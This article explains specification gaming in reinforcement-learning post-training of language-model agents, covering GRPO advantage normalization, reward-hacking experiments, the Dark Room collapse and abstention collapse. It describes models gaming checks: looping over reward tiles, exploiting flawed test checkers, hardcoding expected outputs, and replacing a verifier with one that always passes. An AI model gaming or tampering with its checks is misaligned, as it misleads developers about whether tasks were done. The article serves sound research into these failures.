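# Specification gaming in reinforcement-learning post-training of language-model agents

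## How language-model agents are trained by reward, and what it means to game one

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the written objective of a task without achieving what its designer intended. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, and the best-known early cases involve video games and simulated robots. It now matters to developers of language models because reinforcement learning has become a large part of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. In this stage, developers often train the model as an agent, which takes actions such as running a command or searching a database, reads the results, and continues until it ends the attempt. Code then scores the attempt, and specification gaming is possible wherever that code gives a good score to behaviour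 the developers did not want.

### The training loop

Developers can teach a model by imitation, giving it example outputs to copy. *SpecRL* (2026) notes that the accuracy and coverage of the examples then limit what the model can learn, and that imitation cannot directly use feedback such as "this program does not compile". Reinforcement learning trains the model on this kind of feedback instead of on example outputs.

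In each turn of the loop, the model receives a prompt that states a task and makes a complete attempt at it, which researchers call an episode (also a rollout or trajectory). An episode can be one long text that ends in the answer to a mathematics problem, or an agent's whole chain of actions and their results. The training code then computes a score for the episode, called the written reward. An optimiser uses the scores to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make outputs from high-scoring episodes slightly more probable and outputs from low-scoring episodes slightly less probable. The adjusted model then receives the next prompt. Researchers call the model in this role a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs and actions.

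The training loop can strengthen only what the model happens to produce, because nobody shows the model what a good attempt looks like. The designer's intention influences the model only through the written reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a large run of this kind, which trained a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each of 10,400 steps, the company drew 32 questions and sampled 16 outputs for each. The written reward had two parts with equal weight. An accuracy reward checked the final answer against a known solution or, for programming problems, ran the code on test cases. A format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between designated tags. Neither part scored the reasoning itself. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company said it scored these tasks with fixed rules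 instead of a second neural network because it had seen models learn to exploit neural judges during large-scale training.

A reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one, so the optimiser needs a baseline to compare it with. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model of similar size to predict that baseline, at a heavy cost in memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which DeepSeek-AI also used for R1-Zero. GRPO samples a group of G episodes for the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of episode i, which sets the direction and strength of the update, is

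Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where rᵢ is the reward of that episode and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. Suppose that one episode in a group of four scores 1 and the other three score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful episode has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Only differences within the group count: adding half a point to all four rewards would leave every advantage unchanged. In the simplest version of the method, every token of an episode (a token is a word or fragment of a word) receives the same advantage. If an agent made five useful tool calls and three pointless ones on its way to a success, the update reinforces all eight.

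Most GRPO runs also track a KL penalty and entropy. The KL penalty grows with the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. Entropy measures how varied the policy's outputs are for a given input.

### What counts as gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gave the account that later papers on language models still cite. The DeepMind researchers had collected around 60 cases in which an agent met the literal terms of its objective but missed the intended outcome. They used "specification" broadly, to cover the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward. They put the fault in the specification rather than the learning algorithm, because an algorithm is meant to find behaviour that scores well, and exploiting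 a high-scoring loophole succeeds by that standard. A better algorithm may therefore find a loophole that a weaker one would have missed.

The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Krakovna and colleagues classify the target points as a shaped reward, which gives credit for intermediate steps to make learning easier. In this case, that credit changed which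 behaviour earned the most reward.

Language models do much the same thing in a simplified version of the race. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of small grid-based test environments to text and trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on them with GRPO. In their Boat Race, an agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and a hidden score that isn't used in training records whether it completes laps. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the written reward settled at about +22 while the hidden score ended near 0, against roughly +50 for an agent that completes laps. The 7-billion result rests on three seeds (repetitions with different random starting conditions), and they stopped the 14-billion run before it had fully converged. In CoastRunners,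 the boat's strategy scored higher than finishing the race, whereas Çağatan and Zhao describe lap completion as the best policy overall, one that their models never sampled. A model can therefore learn a shortcut that isn't the highest-scoring behaviour the written reward allows, as long as the shortcut scores higher than the alternatives the model tries.

A written reward may reveal little about whether an agent did the intended task. This is easiest to see where a researcher has built the gap between the two on purpose. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026), a single-author preprint, studies a small agent that is not a language model in a five-by-five room with four patches of dirt. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. The agent can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and the sensor does not distinguish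 between the two. Over 20 layouts, a hand-written policy that covered all the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and disposed of none, while one that used the bin scored 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 patches. A network trained on the sensor's signal in one fixed layout reached a sensor reading of 23 and disposed of nothing.

The terminology is unsettled. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists reward gaming, specification gaming, reward tampering and goal misgeneralization among the terms that the literature treats as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) observe that some researchers reserve "reward hacking" for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of a scoring function, including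 by a model already in use. They count an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly. Some formal definitions also require that the true objective gets worse as the written reward improves. The two-part test is more useful for reading a training run, partly because it does not depend on the model's motives, and a model can game a reward without representing the reward, the designer or the difference between them.

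### Neighbouring failures

A poor result alone is not evidence of gaming, because an agent that cannot do the task fails on both the written reward and the intended goal. Çağatan and Zhao tested their Qwen models before training and found them near the floor on both scores, which lets them attribute the later gap to training. Inability can also conceal a tendency to game. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models, in which one model of each pair had received additional reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The further-trained model exploited its specification more often in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. But they also noticed that the earlier models had more trouble making progress in the complicated settings, sometimes so much that they could not have exploited anything. Some of the increase may therefore come from greater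 competence, and the comparison does not show how much.

Training runs also break down, satisfying neither the written objective nor the intended one. Çağatan and Zhao tried adding an entropy bonus, a small reward for varied output, hoping their models would explore more. The bonus changed almost nothing at a weight of 0.01, but at 0.1 the models produced incoherent text and the reward swung erratically at large negative values.

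Reward tampering is closer to gaming, and researchers distinguish the two differently. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods of detecting reward hacking, applies the term to a model that changes the mechanism that computes its reward. In one of its examples, a model solving a number puzzle has access to the file that checks the solution, and it replaces the checking function with one that always passes. In another, a model has to write a program that groups documents, and it hardcodes the expected groups. The scoring code in the second example still works as its designer wrote it, and the benchmark classifies the example as gaming the evaluation. Krakovna and colleagues take a broader view and count tampering among the problems that a solution to specification gaming must overcome. The narrower usage has a practical advantage because the remedies differ. A developer can stop tampering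 by denying the model write access to the scoring code, but this doesn't fix an intact scoring function that rewards the wrong thing.

A model may also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses that name for cases where a model received correct feedback throughout training but, in a new situation, competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend, rather than getting stuck or acting at random. The clearest demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that gives 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ran past it to the end. Reaching the coin and going right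 had earned identical rewards in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the first. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result.

Goal misgeneralization can be distinguished from specification gaming partly by when the failure appears. An agent that games its specification already misses the intended goal during training, while still earning a high written reward. In CoinRun, the agent did well on both the intended goal and the written reward until the coin moved, and then it did worse on both. The two categories can overlap. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a designer can specify a goal badly and the model can then also generalize badly, and it treats reward tampering as a possible kind of misgeneralization.

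### An invented example: repairing a server

The environment and numbers in this example are invented. A company wants to train an agent to repair faults on a server. In each episode, the agent receives a description of a fault, calls tools to read logs and inspect settings, and then either applies a fix or ends the episode without one. The training code computes the reward from this table.

| Event | Written reward |
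|---|---|
| Correct fix | +1 |
| Wrong fix | −0.5 |
| Episode ends without a fix | 0 |
| Each tool call | −0.02 |
| Well-formed output, once per episode | +0.1 |

Every row has a sensible reason. A wrong fix is penalized more than no fix because it can damage a running service. Tool calls take time and money. Output that the server cannot parse is useless, and a little credit for valid syntax helps an untrained model get started. The designer was fairly restrained about format compared with *DeepSeek-R1*, where it carried the same weight as accuracy. Even so, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each component a designer adds to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit.

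A typical attempt uses five tool calls. If the output is well-formed, the penalty for the calls cancels the reward for format, and the possible episodes have these total rewards.

| Episode | Task | Tool calls | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five calls, correct fix | +1 | −0.10 | +0.10 | +1.00 |
| Five calls, wrong fix | −0.5 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Five calls, no fix | 0 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
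| No calls, no fix | 0 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The company wants the outcome in the first row. But an agent that rarely finds the right fix loses half a point on most of its attempts, and it can avoid that loss by attempting nothing. This is the first of three patterns that can follow from a reward like this. The second is collecting reward for format, since the code gives 0.1 for well-formed output whatever it contains. In a group where no episode repairs the server, that 0.1 may account for most of the difference in reward between episodes.

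The third pattern is drift away from the starting model, which differs from the other two because no row of the table rewards it. KL divergence measures this drift. A rising value is compatible with success, since an agent that learns to repair servers must also move away from the model it started as. It can also be a symptom of gaming, though an unreliable one. A practitioner's post, *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, describes a run in which a Qwen model, rewarded for short completions, began to fill its limit of 256 tokens with random numbers. The KL divergence climbed as the output degenerated. But all completions now had the same length and so the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the optimiser had only the KL penalty left to reduce. The divergence soon fell back and stayed at about 0.05 for the rest of the run, while the reward remained flat.

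## How a shortcut is found and reinforced

A model learns to rely on a shortcut only if three conditions hold. It must produce the shortcut at least once, and the episode containing it must score above its group's average. The shortcut must also remain easier to repeat than the intended solution, so that it keeps appearing in later groups while the intended solution rarely does. Any of these conditions can fail, and sometimes gaming never occurs because the model doesn't find the shortcut.

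### Discovery

How soon a shortcut appears depends on how often the starting model tries it and on how many episodes the run contains. The run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero sampled 512 episodes per step, or about 5.3 million in all. At that rate, a shortcut that the model tries once in 10,000 episodes would appear about every 20 steps, while one that it tries once in ten million would probably never appear. (This assumes a fixed probability. In practice, training on other behaviour can raise or lower it.)

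*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to produce gaming on purpose. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. For each type, it wrote a flawed checker that the exploit could fool and a secure checker for comparison. Some exploits were trivial, such as inserting a particular string as a comment. In a harder one, the checker computed the expected outputs from the same inputs it passed to the submitted program, so the program could change those inputs to cases with known answers. The problem descriptions contained hints that could, at least in principle, let a model work out the exploit. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models on these problems, mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions, and tried single and repeated attempts, different mixes of exploits and different training settings. The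 models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

In EleutherAI's example run, the gap between the flawed checker's reward and the secure checker's reward grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even this gap overstates the gaming, because many of the episodes behind it contained genuine but buggy programs that passed because the flawed checker tested too little.

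The models may have been capable of exploits but unlikely to try them. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI speculates that this difference is related to the slow learning in its reinforcement-learning runs. The link remains a conjecture, partly because the fine-tuned Qwen model was larger than the ones in those runs.

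*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, reliably learned to game a varied set of exploitable coding environments, and that this behavior carried over to environments with a different structure. Both the models and the environments differ from EleutherAI's, so comparing the results does not show which difference made discovery easier. The comparison does suggest that the Qwen result does not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

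Chance also affects when hacking begins. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled episodes include it. The paper treats onset as a probability distribution because repeated runs of the same recipe can reach it at different times. A model that hacks little at first may discover the exploit during training and quickly come to use it more often, so a low initial rate is weak evidence that a run is safe.

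When reward hacking begins also depends on the kind of shortcut. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards based on lists of written criteria, with known biases in the scoring. Hacking began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the bias. The paper attributes the difference to how closely the biased feature was entangled with real task completion early in training. If good answers already tend to have the feature, the model will often sample it along with a good answer and doesn't need to find it separately. The paper distinguishes this ease of discovery from exploitability, which it measures by how much the written reward grows after hacking begins.

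### How group normalization magnifies small rewards

Once the model has sampled a shortcut, its effect on training depends on the other episodes in the group. The simplest case is a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If every episode in a group fails, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent. With success probability p and group size G, a group is silent with probability

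p^G + (1 − p)^G

where the first term covers groups that succeed throughout and the second covers all-fail groups. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight are silent. Bay and Yearick put the rate at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates. In a single-seed run with groups of four, *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) found that 69% of logged groups produced no gradient.

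A group in which every attempt fails can still provide a training signal if the reward includes anything besides success. Consider four failed repairs by the hypothetical server agent from the previous section. Each used five tool calls and applied a wrong fix, and only two produced well-formed output. Their rewards are −0.5, −0.5, −0.6 and −0.6, with a mean of −0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The table shows the resulting advantages with the format credit at 0.1 and with it reduced to 0.01.

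| Output of the failed repair | Reward, credit 0.1 | Advantage | Reward, credit 0.01 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | −0.50 | +1 | −0.59 | +1 |
| Well-formed | −0.50 | +1 | −0.59 | +1 |
| Malformed | −0.60 | −1 | −0.60 | −1 |
| Malformed | −0.60 | −1 | −0.60 | −1 |

The tenfold cut changes nothing, because it shrinks the differences between rewards and the standard deviation by the same factor. In general, suppose that the episodes of a group share a task reward C and differ only in a small extra reward, so that rᵢ = C + λfᵢ, where fᵢ is the extra behaviour and λ is the weight the designer gives it. The mean is C + λ·mean(f) and the standard deviation is λ·std(f). The advantage is then

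Aᵢ = λ(fᵢ − mean(f)) / (λ·std(f)) = (fᵢ − mean(f)) / std(f)

and λ has cancelled. Without the division, the advantages in the example would be ±0.05 at the original credit and ±0.005 after the cut.

This distorts the designer's priorities. If one of four well-formed attempts repairs the server and the others apply wrong fixes, the success earns a reward of +1 and each failure −0.5, which gives the successful episode an advantage of +1.73. The difference in reward between success and failure is fifteen times the difference that format made, yet the advantage is less than twice the one format produced. Failures are also much more common early in training. At a success rate of 5%, about 81% of groups of four contain no success, and in those groups format can set the direction of the update wherever it varies. The format habit is also easier to repeat, because correct syntax is the same for every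 fault, whereas each fault needs its own repair. The pressure toward correct format ends when all the outputs in a group are well-formed.

The exact numbers vary slightly between implementations. Some divide by the sample standard deviation, which uses n − 1 in place of n, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does in a derivation. The advantages in the example then become ±0.87, still independent of λ. Most code also adds a tiny constant ε to the denominator to avoid division by zero, so λ no longer cancels once the differences in reward are as small as ε. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two episodes per group, the division preserves only the sign of the difference in reward. A lead of 0.001 then counts as much as a lead of 1.

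The effect is milder when rewards are either 0 or 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, says that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards gives nearly unanimous groups more influence. This is true of individual episodes, since a lone success among eight has an advantage of about 2.65, against 1 for each success in an even split. But Bay and Yearick prove that with 0-or-1 rewards, the group's whole update is proportional to that standard deviation, which is largest for an even split. A group with one success in eight therefore contributes about 66% as much as an evenly split group, compared with 44% without the division.

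Fractional rewards are riskier than 0/1 rewards when advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, because the division can magnify very small differences. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, used Reddit threads with replies from several people to train models to recommend films, books and music. They considered scoring each recommended title by the share of repliers who had named it. Suppose that one list in a group contains a title named by 1 of 40 repliers, and the other lists contain no title that anyone named. After the division, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the title. With 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, the scaling stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. One run with the fractional reward, on Llama-3.2-3B, diverged after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. However, a Qwen3.5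 model with 2 billion parameters trained normally on the same kind of reward when list length was controlled, and dividing by the standard deviation helped. Li and colleagues therefore describe the amplification as a worst case rather than a typical outcome.

### The Dark Room experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a preprint from July, is the most detailed test of this mechanism in agents. It reports 74 preregistered training runs, a few of them unfinished at the time of writing. Wang added cryptographic fingerprints of the predictions to a public file before the corresponding runs ended, so readers can check that he did not write the predictions afterwards. Most of the runs train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An episode lasts at most 50 steps. The reward is 10 for success and 0 for failure, minus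 0.1 for each invalid action.

Because success is rare at first, developers often add a reward for intermediate steps. In Wang's version, the agent predicts its next observation at each step, including its location and the state of any container, and a fixed rule compares the prediction with what the environment returns. If Φₜ is the accuracy at step t, between 0 and 1, the added reward is λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with λ set to 0.1. The intermediate terms cancel over an episode, so the total added reward cannot exceed 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success. The design resembles potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof does not apply here because the model's own predictions determine Φ.

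All eleven runs that kept this reward and GRPO's usual division collapsed despite the bound, nine in ALFWorld and two in WebShop, a simulated online shop. This count excludes a synthetic environment where the agents had almost no success to lose. The table shows the main ALFWorld runs, one at each model size. The baseline column shows success on 140 test games after training without the prediction reward.

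| Model | Highest early success | First evaluation at zero | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18.8% at step 15 | Step 30 | 17.9% |
| 4B | 34.4% at step 25 | Step 85 | 42.9% |
| 8B | 40.6% at step 20 | Step 65 | 45.0% |

All three models ended up predicting their observations perfectly but using all 50 steps of each episode without success. Wang had predicted that the 8B model would collapse last, but it did not. When he replayed a collapsed 1.7B model and a healthy one for 12 episodes, the collapsed model visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for the healthy one. It repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%, and only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3%. An agent that repeats one harmless action can predict exactly what it will observe. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why minds, if they minimize surprise, don't simply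 stay in a dark room.

Wang attributes the collapse to the cancellation derived above. In an all-fail group, episode i has the return Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ − pᵢ, where sᵢ is its accumulated prediction score and pᵢ its penalties for invalid actions. By Proposition 1 of the preprint, the advantage tends to (sᵢ − mean(s)) / std(s), which does not contain λ, when λ·std(s) is much larger than both std(p) and ε. If the penalties dominate, the advantage depends only on them, so λ again has no effect. The weight λ affects the advantage only when λ·std(s) and std(p) are similar, or when both are small enough for ε to matter.

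The magnification is stronger than in the example of four repairs because the code treats every step as a separate sample and normalizes over all steps of a group together, up to 200 values instead of four. The largest possible advantage is about 1.73 among four values (1.5 with the sample standard deviation) and about 14 among 200 with either formula. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation.

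To test the cancellation, he trained the 4B model with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend, and final success was 1%, 0% and 1%. These results match the proposition, but they cannot show whether predictions or penalties caused the spread, since λ cancels in both cases. The baseline runs are more informative because they had the same penalties and the same division, and none of them collapsed.

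As the agent drifts toward predictable behaviour, it succeeds less often. This produces more all-fail groups, in which predictability can dominate the advantage and reinforce the drift. In two runs where Wang logged the share of all-fail groups, it rose to 100% and stayed there. The final policy scores poorly even on the written reward. It receives at most 0.1 per episode from prediction, while an agent that solved only 5% of its tasks would average 0.5 from success. The optimizer reached this policy by comparing episodes within failed groups, where none received the much larger reward for success.

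Several further runs removed one ingredient at a time. The results below are for the 4B model in ALFWorld with the same seed. The middle column shows the average of the last six evaluations during training (32 episodes each), and the right-hand column shows the later test on 140 games.

| Training | During training | 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% | 42.9% |
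| Standard GRPO, prediction reward | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, no division by standard deviation | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |

Changing the single setting that controls the division raised success from almost nothing to the baseline level. The prediction reward produced no measurable gain, since the run without it did at least as well. Dropping all-fail groups while keeping the division also prevented the collapse. In training, this run finished about ten points below the baseline, which Wang attributes partly to the filter discarding between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step. On the 140 games the difference was about two points, so it is uncertain how much the filter reduces success.

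Magnification alone was not enough. When Wang replaced the prediction score with random values of the same variance, success fell to 23.4%, but the agent did not settle into a fixed state. The policy couldn't control the noise, so it had no behaviour to converge on. Removing the division after a policy had collapsed did not restore it, and one such run stayed at zero success through all 11 evaluations over the next 50 steps.

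Wang also derived a rule to warn of a collapse. It raises an alarm once entropy has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 0.95, and average episode length has reached 95% of the limit. He set the thresholds on four collapsed runs and then applied the rule once to fourteen others. It detected all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps before success fell permanently to near zero. It raised one alarm among the eleven healthy runs, on a run that later tested below the baseline. Entropy alone would have been misleading, because in one healthy run it fell to 0.04 just before success jumped from 28% to 59%.

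The rule made only three detections, and two of the eleven healthy runs had already informed its design. Wang did not apply it to the collapses that occurred after the evaluation date. The rule is also specific to this kind of reward because it includes a condition on prediction accuracy.

The wider study is also limited to one author, one model family, one software framework and one design of prediction reward. The ALFWorld comparisons used 32 episodes per step for 150 steps, a quarter of the usual training budget. Most of the runs that test the mechanism, including both rescues, used a single seed, although the collapse of the 4B model recurred with a second seed. The difference between 51.6% and 49.5% is well within the noise and supports only a claim of parity. The difference between roughly 50% and zero is much harder to attribute to chance, and it recurred in a small version of WebShop,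 where success fell from 60.4% to 1.0% and returned to 59.4% without the division.

### Whether outcome rewards reinforce bad steps

Researchers often explain bad habits in agents more simply, saying that all steps of an episode share one advantage, so a success also reinforces the mistakes made on the way to it. In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) dispute that this is why such mistakes persist. The same mistake also occurs in failed episodes, where it receives a negative advantage, so whether it is reinforced overall depends on the balance between its positive and negative advantages.

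Suppose that the policy makes a certain mistake with probability q. An attempt without the mistake fails with probability p, and one with it fails with probability p + r. The overall success rate is then 1 − p − qr. If success earns 1 and failure 0, a successful episode has an advantage of p + qr and a failed one has p + qr − 1, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. Weighting these by how often the mistake accompanies each outcome gives

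q(1 − p − r)(p + qr) + q(p + r)(p + qr − 1) = qr(q − 1)

which is negative whenever the mistake adds some risk and the policy does not make it every time. With p = 0.4, r = 0.2 and q = 0.5, for example, the expected advantage is −0.05. A pointless but harmless step has r = 0, and its gains and losses cancel on average. Any single update may still reinforce it by accident. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a flawed action could gain a positive expected advantage if it appeared more often in successful episodes.

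Yet bad habits persist. In ALFWorld, the researchers found that repeated actions were more common in failed episodes, as their argument requires, but that the share of repetitions the model made consistently grew during training. They attribute this to gradient coupling, in which an update that strengthens a good action in one situation also strengthens a similar but wrong action in another. This can happen because successive prompts in an episode are nearly identical and the agent has few actions to choose from. When they trained a model on one action for a single step, the probabilities of similar actions also shifted. The correction qr(q − 1) is strongest at q = 0.5 and weakens above it. In the example it shrinks from −0.05 to −0.018 when q reaches 0.9, so training corrects a common mistake less strongly than an occasional one.

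As a remedy, Liu and colleagues trained the agent to classify actions as good or bad alongside its main task. The average success rate in ALFWorld rose from 80.8% to 86.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 89.7% to 92.0% for the 7B version. These gains are consistent with gradient coupling but could have another cause, because the method also added new information to the training, including judgements of individual actions by a larger model, DeepSeek V3.

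Their argument is compatible with Wang's result because the negative expected advantage comes from comparing successes with failures. When every attempt in a group fails, there is no such comparison, and any extra reward can determine which behaviour the update strengthens. The argument also does not rule out reinforcement of a shortcut that passes the outcome check without completing the task. Such a shortcut lowers the risk of a failing score, which makes r negative and the expected advantage positive, so GRPO reinforces it as it would a real improvement.

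## Doing nothing when failure is penalised and inaction is free

An agent that fails at most of its tasks can sometimes raise its reward by no longer attempting them. This happens when a failed attempt costs more than no attempt and the agent succeeds too rarely to make up the difference. In the invented server-repair example, a correct fix earns 1, a wrong fix loses 0.5, and a typical attempt costs 0.10 in tool calls. (The format credit is the same either way.) If the agent succeeds with probability p, an attempt is worth on average

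p − 0.5(1 − p) − 0.10 = 1.5p − 0.6

and stopping at once is worth 0. Below p = 0.4, stopping pays better.

Suppose the agent starts out repairing 10% of faults, with an average reward of −0.45 per attempt. If it switches to doing nothing, its average reward rises to 0 (or from −0.35 to +0.10 with the format credit included), and its success rate falls to zero. A chart of mean reward would therefore show improvement even though the agent had stopped repairing faults.

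The same calculation works for other rewards. If success earns 1, failure loses w, and an attempt costs c, then attempting beats a free stop when

p > (w + c) / (1 + w)

| Penalty for failure (w) | Cost of an attempt (c) | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Anything above 0% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 40% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4.5 | 0 | 82% |

If the environment also pays an amount a for doing nothing, a joins the numerator and the threshold rises further.

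Under GRPO, the switch to inaction can happen quickly. In a group of four where three episodes apply a wrong fix and one stops at once, the idle episode gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single successful repair would get among three failures. As with the format credit, halving the penalty for a wrong fix would not change this advantage. If 10% of attempts succeed, about 73% of groups with three attempts and one stop contain no success, and in all of those the idle episode has the highest reward.

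The p in these formulas is also the agent's current success rate, not the rate it could reach with practice. An agent that could learn to repair 60% of faults would earn more on average by attempting repairs once it reached that rate. But while it repairs only 10%, it earns more by stopping, and once it stops, it produces no repairs to learn from.

### Abstaining from questions

Developers deliberately use the same kind of reward to train models to admit when they don't know an answer. If a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", a model loses nothing by guessing, so developers penalise wrong answers and give abstention a neutral score. TruthRL, a training method from 2025, gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected reward of p − (1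 − p) = 2p − 1, so the threshold for answering rather than abstaining is p = 0.5 for every question.

Pan and colleagues' method adjusts how strongly training rewards abstention on each question. For a group of sampled episodes, it estimates p as the share of attempted answers that were correct, then adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of every abstaining episode. This term ranges from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. They add it after GRPO's normalization. When they added it to the reward instead, it raised the group average on hard questions, which weakened the signal for the rare correct answers. Average accuracy dropped from 67.07% to 66.31%.

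Under the +1, −1, 0 scheme, an abstaining episode already has a positive advantage when most attempts in its group fail and a negative one when most succeed. Adding 1 − 2p increases the magnitude of both without changing their sign, so the threshold stays the same. The measured benefit is correspondingly modest. With 8-billion-parameter models, 656 training questions and a single seed, the method beat its unadjusted version on 17 of 31 test sets for the quality of abstention, and on 11 of 24 for accuracy. The adjustment has no effect when every episode in a group abstains, because there are no attempts from which to estimate p.

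### How abstention can become permanent

A penalty for errors gives the right incentive to an agent that knows its chance of answering each question correctly and acts on it. It answers when that chance is above the threshold and declines otherwise. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can instead produce a model that declines nearly everything, including questions it would almost always get right.

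Their analysis separates the decision to answer from the answer itself. A number v inside the model controls the decision, so that the probability of answering is P = 1/(1 + e^−v). If the answer would be correct with probability q, answering is worth m = (1 + w)q − w on average and abstaining is worth 0. The expected reward is P·m, and its gradient, which tells the optimiser how to change v, is

P(1 − P)·m

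The factor P(1 − P) approaches zero as the model stops answering. Training therefore does very little to increase how often a model answers once it almost never does, even on a question where m is positive.

A KL penalty might seem to guard against this. But for a yes-or-no decision, the gradient of the KL divergence is

P(1 − P)·(v − v₀)

where v₀ is the starting value of v. The distance v − v₀ keeps growing as the model drifts, but the same factor P(1 − P) shrinks much faster. The following values are for a model that began by answering 88% of the time and faces a question it gets right 90% of the time, with a penalty of 1 for errors. They show the size of each force, both of which push toward answering.

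| Probability of answering | Push from the reward | Pull of the KL penalty, before its coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.072 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.0079 | 0.065 |
| 0.1% | 0.0008 | 0.0089 |
| 0.01% | 0.00008 | 0.0011 |

The total penalty for drifting is also limited. For this model, complete silence gives a KL divergence of only about 2.1. At a typical coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is about 0.02, which is small compared with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer.

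These forces explain why the model stays silent. It becomes silent in the first place if three conditions hold together: answering everything loses points on average, the model sometimes chooses to abstain during training, and the questions share parameters that have limited ability to tell them apart, so that training the model to decline hard questions also makes it less likely to answer easy ones. If each question had its own value of v, the model would settle close to the correct threshold.

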